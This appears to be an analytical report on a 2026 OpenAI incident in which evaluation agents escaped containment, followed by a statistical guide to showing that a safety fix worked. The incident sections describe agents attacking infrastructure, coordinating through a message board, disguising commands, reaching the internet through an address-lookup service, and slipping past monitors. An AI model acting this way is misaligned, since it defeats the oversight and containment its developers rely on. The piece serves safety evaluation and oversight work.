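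After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reported that this rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) instead of the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

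This is a very large effect for a change that doesn't alter the weights, but its practical effect is hard to judge. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and gave no absolute rates, and "can drop" may describe the best case. In an evaluation with 20,000 agents, a fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave about 100 agents attacking the infrastructure, while a fall from 1% to 0.01% would leave two. Even two might be too many, because in July a single agent started the main message board and the others found it.

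Still, the result shows why a developer can't clear a model for service without saying how it will run. OpenAI could learn little from GPT-5.6 Sol's good record in ChatGPT about how the model would behave on an impossible task with a different prompt and almost unlimited time. An alarming result from a stripped-down evaluation may also greatly overstate how often the product would behave the same way.

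OpenAI could not simply have used the whole production setup in July, because a prompt that urges restraint or a filter that blocks attacks would have lowered the score the evaluation was meant to measure. Monitors don't have this drawback, since they can watch an agent without changing how it performs and stop it only if it leaves the task. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding, but not these evaluations.

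When OpenAI later tested its current monitoring system on records of the incident, it concluded that the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That margin is useful, but the page could still have come two days after agents first reached the internet. The test also probably overstates how well the system would detect a new kind of failure, because OpenAI had used what it learned during the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising these particular behaviours.

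Staff also have to act on an alarm. The one on June 27 came early enough for them to prevent everything that followed, and they had even identified the message board.

Future models may also be harder to monitor. The agents in July usually wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI found that the chain of thought of its next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI said none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its monitors read.

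All the figures on safeguards come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand transcripts, but their agreed scope excluded the planned repairs, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Fortune that terms like these made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. But Wijk and colleagues thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still running.

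### Stricter conditions for restarting

OpenAI took much broader measures after July 20 than it had two weeks earlier. It blocked ExploitGym completely and removed the package server from the agents' environment. By July 23, it had restricted access to the weights of Internal Model 1's family and reported that all work with those models was shut down. However, staff found and stopped one more version on July 29.

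OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company resumed other work. At first, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, while others had to wait for further changes. This is slower than declaring the whole environment fixed, but it requires someone to check what each workload can reach.

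OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them in tests and extend monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct response to Hugging Face alone. It was also preparing for Astra, a model it suspected of having critical cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI did not explain why it chose two weeks.

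OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards. This limits the damage if something is still wrong. But small runs may end before a problem appears, and OpenAI's own review had found that serious communication between agents increased over the course of training. The large run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that two days later the company restarted a large run it had previously paused, apparently the same one. The company said it had put its new safety and security requirements in place, but it published no results from the smaller runs and no score they had to reach.

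OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation. For Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. That is enough to create pressure for exceptions, especially in large experiments.

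The 30-minute rule addresses what went wrong on June 27, when the evaluation continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the staff who receive them then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI said it was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

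The rules on who can approve a restart were less developed. OpenAI said its revised incident plan would specify who may stop a run, impose containment and approve restoration. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the group's work. The company did not say which of them, if any, must approve a restart before work resumes, or whether any of them can block it.

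OpenAI wanted to improve the models' behaviour as well as strengthen security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. It also tested models on the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra had played no part in the July incident, so its result was evidence for a replacement rather than for a repaired Internal Model 1.

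### How the new rules worked in September

The escape on September 20 came less than a month after the large run restarted, and it led to OpenAI's second pause. An agent in a training run could not reach the web directly, so it sent questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. The method was new, but OpenAI had warned in its August report about this type of weakness, in which a supporting service offers an indirect way out.

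Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitors caught the activity about 15 minutes after the agent got through, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that they stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, they missed it by about two hours.

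OpenAI then found other cases of agents getting out by the same route. Its monitors had rated some of these as less serious than they were. In certain cases, an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had been taken as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside world. The timed-out command in OpenAI's earlier replay test could be misread in the same way.

The company handled one thing better than in July. It had a safety case, an argument for why the run was safe, based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. When the agent got out, staff could see which assumption had failed and what they needed to re-establish before starting again. They also planned a fresh run instead of resuming training on that model, even though its rewards had correctly penalised the behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz had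 suggested a similar remedy for frequent incidents.

The second pause ended on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that its red-teaming agents had reached the internet and communicated across barriers, but that it had found no route out they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This is better evidence than the three failed connections in July because the agents were actively looking for ways out, but it doesn't rule out a difficult route that a persistent agent might find.

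That was the latest restart OpenAI had described by early December 2026. Astra had been rolling out to the public since September. Internal Model 1 had not returned, as far as OpenAI's statements show. The company had not said whether ExploitGym was running again in its original form, or whether all the research workloads it paused in the summer had resumed.

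## How long must a system run without failure to show that a fix worked?

A system's record can look clean because nobody noticed the failures, as happened for twelve days after OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, 2026. Even if every failure would be noticed, the record can be too short to show that a fix worked. A developer can use statistics to calculate fairly exactly how much failure-free running is enough, provided it counts exposure and decides in advance what failure rate it would accept.

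### The zero-failure test

Suppose a patched agent has a probability p of failing seriously on each task, independently of the others. The probability that it completes n tasks without a serious failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 100, the agent has a 90% chance of completing 10 tasks without a serious failure, a 37% chance of completing 100, and just under a 5% chance of completing 299. So if it does complete 299, either its failure rate is below 1 in 100 or it had a run of successes that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

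For any other failure rate p, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the required number of trials, n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

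When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so the number of clean trials needed, n, is about 3/p. Rearranging gives the *rule of three*: after n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An agent that has completed 600 tasks without failure probably fails on fewer than 1 task in 200.

For a system that runs continuously, counting time is easier. If failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failures in T hours is exp(−λT), and the 95% upper bound on λ after T hours without failure is about 3/T.

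*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this kind of test as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering, where a single run can be very expensive. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses its use on software meant to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 occasions. The plan was to give it 5,000 simulated emergencies, slightly more than the 4,603 in the table, and to accept no failures.

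A target of 1 in 1,000 is modest for a reactor, but it was acceptable because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system with no software. Much stricter targets soon become impossible to test. A thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years without a catastrophic error to demonstrate the aviation target of one per billion flight hours. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

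### What 95% confidence means

In a test at 95% confidence, an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. That doesn't mean an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Suppose 100 patched agents take the test. Ninety of the patches were useless and left the agent exactly at the limit, and the other ten worked perfectly. All ten fixed agents pass, and so do four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the agents that pass are no better than before. To say how probable it is that a particular agent is fit, the developer also needs an estimate of how often such patches work, which Bayesian methods can take into account.

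An agent that passes may also still fail often in service. If it fails just under once in 1,000 tasks and handles 10,000 tasks a week, it will fail nearly ten times a week. Littlewood and Wright made a related point about the reactor when they noted that a 99% bound leaves a 1% possibility that the true rate is higher, and doesn't show how much higher it could be.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that someone notices every failure. None of these is safe to assume with AI agents.

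### Comparing a patched system with its old record

Developers often have no agreed limit and want to know only whether the patch made a difference. Suppose an agent used to have a serious failure about once every two weeks. If the patch did nothing, the chance of six weeks without one at the same usage is exp(−0.5 × 6), or just under 5%. Six weeks without a serious failure are therefore enough to reject the idea that nothing changed.

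But they don't show how much the failure rate changed. The company needs 12 clean weeks to show with the same confidence that the rate has at least halved, and 60 to show a tenfold reduction, to one failure in 20 weeks. Few companies would keep a useful product on trial for more than a year.

More usage can shorten the wait. If the company can run ten times as many comparable tasks each week, six weeks will provide as much exposure as 60 weeks did before. More often, usage is lower after a patch, because developers usually restore access to a small group first. If that group generates a tenth of the old workload, six weeks of its use equal about four days of the old exposure, and there would be a 74% chance of seeing no failures even if the patch did nothing.

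These calculations treat the old failure rate as known, but a company normally has to estimate it from a few incidents. Suppose it had three serious failures in the four weeks before the pause and none in the four weeks after restoring access. If the true old rate was three every four weeks, an unchanged system would go four weeks without a serious failure only 5% of the time, which looks like good evidence that the patch worked.

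A fairer calculation also allows for luck in the old record. If the patch did nothing and usage stayed the same, each of the three failures was equally likely to come in the four weeks before the patch or the four weeks after it. The chance that all three came before it is (1/2)^3, or 12.5%, so four clean weeks are not strong evidence that the patch worked. If the clean period lasts eight weeks, the four weeks before the patch make up a third of the total, and the chance falls to (1/3)^3, or 3.7%.

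The fewer failures a system had before the patch, the longer it must run without one afterwards. With three failures in four weeks, the company needs about seven clean weeks to get below 5%. With two it needs about 14, and with one it needs 76. So a developer that responsibly pauses a system after its first serious failure will find it hardest to show, from use alone, that the patch worked.

Companies also tend to pause a system after a run of failures, which is partly bad luck. Suppose the true rate is one failure every four weeks. In a year of 13 four-week periods, there is about a 66% chance that at least one period contains three or more failures. A company that pauses after such a period and uses it as the baseline will overestimate the old rate by a factor of three or more. Even if its patch does nothing, there is a 37% chance that the next four weeks will pass without a failure, and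 a 14% chance that the next eight will. The company would get a better baseline from the whole record since the system entered service, including the quiet months, although a new model may not have had any.

### When a failure occurs during the test

One failure weakens the evidence but doesn't make it worthless. With no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.00/n. With one failure, it rises to about 4.74/n, the rate at which a system would have a 5% chance of failing at most once in n trials. With two, it is about 6.30/n. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 4,740 trials if one of them fails, compared with 2,995 if none do.

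The company has to decide beforehand how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans a clean run of 2,995 trials, has one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 trials. A system with a failure rate exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

All this assumes that the company leaves the system alone after the failure, but the company would normally patch it. The clean trials from before the patch were then run on a different version, and they can't simply count towards the new total because the patch may have introduced a new failure. An obvious answer is to repeat the whole test from zero. In the reactor case, some of those involved considered this cautious because it gave the software no credit for earlier successes.

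Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the test can be too lenient, because it also discards the failure. They calculated how much more testing the reactor software would need if the developer kept the failure in the record and assumed that the fix had made no difference. If the software failed on the 1,000th simulated emergency, it would then have to handle 5,635 more without failure, about 1,000 more than in the original test. The remaining test would be shorter than the original only if the failure came after about the 2,033rd emergency. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) repeats their advice to keep the failure in the count.

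They also object that any system will pass eventually if its developer can keep trying. With a 95% test, a system exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if the patches between attempts do nothing. The developer would think the repeated patching had finally worked. An outsider should therefore ask how many versions failed before the one that passed.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledged that their method doesn't allow for a fix that makes the software worse. This limitation matters more for a language model, where training away one habit can produce another. A cautious developer could apply both rules, requiring the new version to complete the full test by itself and the whole series of trials to be long enough to outweigh the earlier failure. In the reactor example, a single failure would then require at least 4,603 clean trials after the patch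 and at least 6,636 trials altogether.

If a developer adjusts its monitor every week, no version may be in use long enough to complete a test. The developer can reasonably count trials from an earlier version when the change could only have made the system safer, such as an extra block on a dangerous command. This reasoning doesn't apply to changes that reduce false alarms, because they might also let real failures through. After OpenAI restored its long-running model, it was making changes to reduce interruptions, so its weeks without failure didn't all test the same version of the safeguards.

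### Good systems that fail and tests that can stop early

The zero-failure test often rejects systems that meet the required limit. In the 2,995-trial test for a limit of 1 in 1,000, a system that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the allowed rate, will be rejected 78% of the time. One that fails once in 10,000 will still be rejected 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. When the test rejects a good patch, staff who believe in the patch will be tempted to explain the failure away.

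In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a *sequential test*, which controls both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of failing a good one. The tester chooses a bad failure rate and a good one, and after every trial calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at the good rate than at the bad one. Suppose the bad rate is 1 in 1,000, the good rate is 1 in 10,000, and the company accepts a 5% risk of each mistake. Each trial without a failure multiplies the ratio by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by ten. The company passes the system if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05) and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

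A system with no failures passes this test after about 3,270 trials, slightly more than in the zero-failure test. One failure adds about 2,560 trials, while a second failure within roughly the first 1,840 trials leads to rejection. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 fails the test about 5% of the time instead of 26%. However, the length of the test isn't known in advance, and it can run for a long time if the system's failure rate lies between the good and bad values.

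Wald's thresholds allow the company to check the results after every trial. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks settled is much riskier. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model's true success rate was 0.65%. Under a lenient stopping rule, the test ended after 120 trials and gave an estimate of 2.7%, about four times too high. Under a stricter setting, it ran for 910 trials and gave an estimate of 0.8%. A developer counting failures can easily make the opposite error and underestimate the failure rate, because a system that fails 0.65% of the time has about a 46% chance of showing no failures in 120 trials.

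A newer sequential method allows for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. They explain the mathematics as a gambler's bet that this chance is below the developer's limit. The gambler starts with one unit of money, gains some whenever a session shows nothing new, and loses some whenever a new kind of failure appears. Once the gambler has 20 units, the developer can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below the limit, no matter how often it has checked the results.

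One test of the method used records of real coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A zero-failure test can rule out a 10% failure rate in only 29 trials, but it needs a system that hardly ever fails. The coding agents failed often and in many ways, and testers had to see a good share of those ways before new ones became uncommon. When an AI judge did much of the checking, the number of sessions that needed a reliable label fell to 896, but the total rose to 8,943.

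### Why many short runs cannot replace long ones

Unlike an agent that has just started, one that has been working for ten hours may have forgotten an instruction, run out of disk space, or spent the last three hours looking for a way past an obstacle. Whether a developer can test the agent with short runs depends on its *hazard*, the chance that it will fail in the next hour if it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard is constant, every hour of testing provides the same amount of evidence, so a thousand one-hour runs are as good as twenty 50-hour runs.

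If the hazard rises during a run, short runs can badly understate the risk. An agent might never fail in its first five hours and then have a 1% chance of failing in each hour after that. A company that runs it 1,000 times for an hour each will see no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% per hour, which would put the risk in a 50-hour run below 14%. The true risk is 36%. Running 10,000 one-hour tests would lower the bound for a 50-hour run to 1.5%, making the company more confident in the wrong answer. Twenty 50-hour runs would take the same 1,000 hours as the first set of tests and would almost certainly include a failure.

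Researchers disagree about how the hazard rate of real agents changes during a task. In 2025, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposed that it is constant, so an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length. Toby Ord, who wrote that paper, later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the hazard rate probably falls as the task continues, which would make long runs safer per hour than short ones.

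Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the data behind this conclusion can't support it. The data come from many tasks, some much harder for an agent than others of the same length. Agents tend to fail early on the hard tasks, so the runs that last longer are mostly on easier ones. The average hazard can then appear to fall even if the hazard rises within every task. Zhao avoided this problem by using repeated runs of the same tasks, and found evidence against a falling hazard for five leading models. But the result relied on assumptions that the data couldn't verify, and in another release of the data it depended on how the human completion times had been obtained. Settling the question would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

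That debate is about agents failing to complete their tasks, and unsafe actions may follow a different pattern. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. In software engineering tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step but 40.4% after a wrong one. The study also found 65 unsafe actions, many of them late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed up resources to keep going. A test that ended before the disk filled up would have missed these late actions.

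Two safety benchmarks also suggest that short tests can miss failures. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), simulated users pressured agents over many turns of conversation, and some agents acted safely for several steps before doing something unsafe. Many of the simulated users were deliberately adversarial, so ordinary use may not produce the same pattern. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents in 180 scenarios with a four-turn limit, then in the same scenarios with a ten-turn limit. The share of unsafe results rose from 43.3% to 49.4% overall, and from 62.9% to 80.0% for failures caused by errors that build up over many steps.

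These increases are smaller than a constant hazard would produce, which would have raised the overall share to about 76% with ten turns. Perhaps the scenarios most likely to cause failures had already done so by turn four, as in Zhao's argument. The benchmark therefore shows that a four-turn test misses some failures, but not that agents become more dangerous with every turn. A developer that doesn't know whether its own agent's hazard rises or falls during a run can't safely infer from short runs how the agent will perform in long ones.

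Testers sometimes try to save time by dividing a long task into stages, preparing the situation at the start of each one, and running the agent from there a few times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such tests would show about a dangerous four-stage task if the agent failed all ten attempts at each stage. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support the same limit for only ten attempts. An agent that saves notes and tries again the next day is closer to the second case. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared starting points.

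The safest approach is to treat one full-length run as one trial. The developer can then use the table directly, so 299 clean runs would show that fewer than 1 in 100 end in a serious failure. If each run takes a week, the developer can start many at once and finish in a week or two, as long as the runs don't affect one another. The developer shouldn't count a run as clean if the test window closes before the run ends.

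When full-length runs are too expensive, the developer can at least measure how the risk changes with length. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing agents on progressively longer tasks and recording how many steps they take before their first violation. If the violations cluster near the end of the longest runs tested, the developer has a good reason not to allow longer runs yet.

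### What "several weeks" could show

In July 2026, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it began restoring its long-running model several weeks earlier. It didn't publish the old failure rate, so outsiders can only try different assumptions about it. "Several weeks" could reasonably mean three to six. The table gives the chance of seeing no serious circumvention in that time if the changes had done nothing and usage had stayed the same.

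| Assumed rate of serious failures before the pause | Chance of three clean weeks | Chance of six clean weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | 5% | 0.2% |
| One in two weeks | 22% | 5% |
| One in four weeks | 47% | 22% |
| One in twelve weeks | 78% | 61% |

If the model had been getting around its restrictions every week, three weeks without an incident would be fairly good evidence that something had improved. If it had done so once a month, six weeks without an incident would be unsurprising even if nothing had improved. OpenAI described two serious incidents in some detail and implied that there were others, but it didn't say how long staff had been using the model when they happened. It may also have paused the model when incidents happened to be unusually frequent, in which case the true rate was lower than the incidents suggested.

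Differences in usage could change these figures a lot. OpenAI described the model's use as limited both before and after the pause, but didn't say which period was busier. If staff used the model half as much after it returned, six weeks of use would be equivalent to only three weeks at the earlier rate.

Six weeks without a serious failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at one every two weeks, whatever the rate was before the fix. That may be tolerable for a small group of staff who are watching for trouble. It would be a poor basis for wider access, because at that rate ten times the usage could mean up to five serious failures a week.

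The length of the runs is another reason for doubt. OpenAI wrote that models of this kind may act on their own for "hours, days, or even weeks", and that a useful evaluation should match the length of real runs. If some of the model's runs last two weeks, a three-week window fits only one complete run, and a six-week window fits three in a row. Staff may have run many at once, but OpenAI didn't say how many runs there were or how long they lasted.

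OpenAI has given this kind of information about other agents. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reports that the company monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months and that no real conversation triggered the highest level of alert. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. Even if the total was only ten million runs, the rule of three would put the rate of top-level alerts below about 1 in 3 million. That figure covers only what the monitor can recognise, and an average over millions of runs is weak evidence about the few longest ones.

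## Can prior confidence in the fix shorten the test?

The zero-failure test requires the same number of clean trials whether a developer has found the exact cause of a failure or has only reworded a prompt in the hope that it helps. *Bayesian inference* can account for that difference. The developer starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for how well the patch worked, and updates it with the test results. The test can be much shorter if the developer has good evidence about the patch, but it can be longer if that evidence is weak. A developer that wants to return its product to service therefore has a motive to treat weak evidence as good.

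### Updating a belief about a patch

Suppose a company patches an agent and thinks there is a 50% chance that the fix is complete, a 30% chance that it cut the failure rate tenfold, and a 20% chance that it changed nothing. The company then runs the agent without a failure for a period in which the old version would have failed three times on average. To update its estimates, the company multiplies each probability by the chance of a failure-free period if that possibility were true, then divides each product by the sum of all three products, which is 0.732.

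| Effect of the patch | Prior probability | Chance of a clean period | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | 50% | 1 | 0.500 | 68% |
| Tenfold reduction | 30% | exp(−0.3) = 0.741 | 0.222 | 30% |
| No change | 20% | exp(−3) = 0.050 | 0.010 | 1% |

The clean period nearly rules out a useless patch, because an unchanged agent would pass it only 5% of the time. But it is weak evidence that the fix is complete rather than partial, since an agent with a tenth of the old failure rate would pass it 74% of the time. If the old agent failed once a week, that partial fix would still leave about five serious failures a year. After a clean period ten times as long, the probability of a complete fix would reach 97%.

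The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the company had thought there was an 80% chance that the patch did nothing, and had split the rest equally, the same clean period would leave a 19% chance of a useless patch. A company could base its prior on how many of its earlier patches for similar failures had held. It should also include every possibility it can think of, because no amount of testing can raise a probability that starts at zero. The table, for example, omits the possibility that a patch replaces the old failure with a new one.

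### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

Few developers could defend a complete set of prior probabilities. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which researchers at City, University of London have developed over the past 15 years, requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can justify. The assessor then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst answer. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes a simple version.

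Suppose a patched agent must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the assessor is 90% confident that it fails on at most 1 in 100,000. The assessor has no opinion about the other 10%. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the 10% only just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. An agent with a much higher failure rate would be less of a problem for the test, because it would probably fail and give itself away. After n clean trials, the probability that the agent meets the limit is then at least

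0.9 × 0.99999^n / (0.9 × 0.99999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n).

With the prior, the probability that this particular agent is fit reaches 95% after 755 clean trials. The zero-failure test requires 2,995, and although its 95% has a different meaning, the comparison shows how much the prior contributes.

| Prior confidence that the agent fails on at most 1 in 100,000 tasks | Clean trials for a 95% probability that it meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 |
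|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 20% | 4,373 |

Prior confidence in the fix shortens the test only if that confidence starts above about 50%. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give an example from driverless cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. If an assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles without a fatality would be enough.

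Such a prior seems hard to justify for a patched language model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that prior knowledge helps substantially if a car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing, but noted that machine learning rules out most established methods for providing such reasons.

Even a prior that looks neutral can be very optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad started with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Under this prior, software needs 4,602 clean trials to give a 99% probability that it will handle the next 46 correctly. They then kept only the probabilities that the prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and assumed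 the worst within each range. The requirement rose to 46,861 trials. The smaller number therefore depended mostly on the exact shape of the prior, which assessors often choose for mathematical convenience.

One failure raised the requirements to 9,229 and 52,320 trials. With some weaker sets of beliefs, no amount of failure-free running after a failure would be enough, because the assessor has given no reason to think the software is reliable enough for the claim.

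### A replacement that is probably better

A developer may know little about the patched version's failure rate but still be fairly sure that the rate is no higher than the old version's. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied how much this belief helps in assessing the new version, using the example of a nuclear plant that replaces its emergency shutdown software.

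In one case, the assessor is 99% confident that the old software fails on at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and 90% confident that the new software is no worse. After 1,000 clean tests of the new software, its worst-case expected failure rate is 1.04 in 1,000. After 10,000 clean tests it is 1.00 in 1,000, and further tests cannot lower it. This is because the assessor has expressed no confidence that the old software is better than 1 in 1,000 or that the new software is better than the old, so in the worst case both fail at exactly that rate.

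The assessor can avoid this by also describing how good the old software might be. Littlewood and colleagues tried a probability distribution for the old software's failure rate, averaging about 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 failure-free tests of the new software. With 90% confidence that the new software was no worse, the tests supported an expected failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. A standard zero-failure test would support that figure with 99% confidence after only 40,394 trials. With complete certainty that the new software was no worse, the tests supported about 1 in 38,000, for which the standard test would need about 175,000 trials. Prior confidence therefore shortened the test when it was complete, but at 90% the method needed more than twice as many trials as the standard test.

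They also warned against using the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one. An assessor who is certain that the new system is better might do this to be cautious, but the prior is cautious only before testing and becomes optimistic once the clean results come in.

Suppose the old agent was equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the same two rates were equally likely for the new agent, 500 clean trials would almost rule out the higher one and leave an expected 1.7 failures per 10,000 tasks. Now suppose the patch improves an agent with the higher rate to 1 in 500 and leaves the better agent unchanged. The new agent is at least as good in both cases, yet after the same 500 clean trials its expected failure rate is 6.3 per 10,000. A partial fix can make a bad agent harder to detect, because an agent that fails once in 500 tasks has a 37% chance of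 passing all 500 trials, while one that fails once in 100 has less than a 1% chance.

For an ordinary bug fix, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could cautiously assume 50% confidence that the new version is no worse, because programmers succeed more often than they do harm. They had found no one in industry who had put a number on this belief. It is unclear whether the same assumption is cautious for retraining a language model, because nobody has comparable records of how often retraining makes a model worse overall.

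### When the old version's record counts

The strictest answer is no. The international safety standard IEC 61508, as Salako and colleagues describe it, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) also warns that old data often make a poor prior because they ignore changes in the system, its use and its surroundings, and recommends asking experts to estimate how much the change affected reliability. Salako and colleagues think the standard is too strict, because small changes can badly damage a system's reliability but rarely do. A long record before a small change is therefore still some evidence that the changed system is reliable.

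The value of prior confidence in the fix depends on why the developer expects an improvement. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, distinguish a new system built by a generally better process from a direct improvement to the old system. A system built by a better process is probably better than a typical old one, but it may be worse than an unusually good one. More failure-free operation of the old system can then lower confidence in the new one, because it suggests that the old system was unusually good and so harder to match.

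With a direct improvement, the developer can make the stronger claim that the new version is probably no worse, however good the old one was. The main example is adding an independent safety monitor, which, like an extra block on a dangerous command, should only remove failures. Some doubt remains because the monitor could itself have a design error.

Under this stronger claim, if the old version has a very long record without failures, the developer can use its confidence in the improvement in place of its prior confidence in the new version. Suppose a company is only 50% confident that its agent fails on at most 1 in 100,000 tasks, but 90% confident that adding a monitor did no harm. With such a record before the change, the company would need 755 failure-free trials afterwards instead of 2,973.

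The mathematics applies only when the old record has no failures, so it can't be used for the kind of failure that led to the system's withdrawal. It could still help with other kinds. If a file agent deleted documents but never leaked any, and the patch only adds a confirmation step before deletions, its record on leaks should carry over. If the patch retrains the agent, that record might not carry over, because retraining could also change how the agent handles confidential files.

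### Failure rates too low to test

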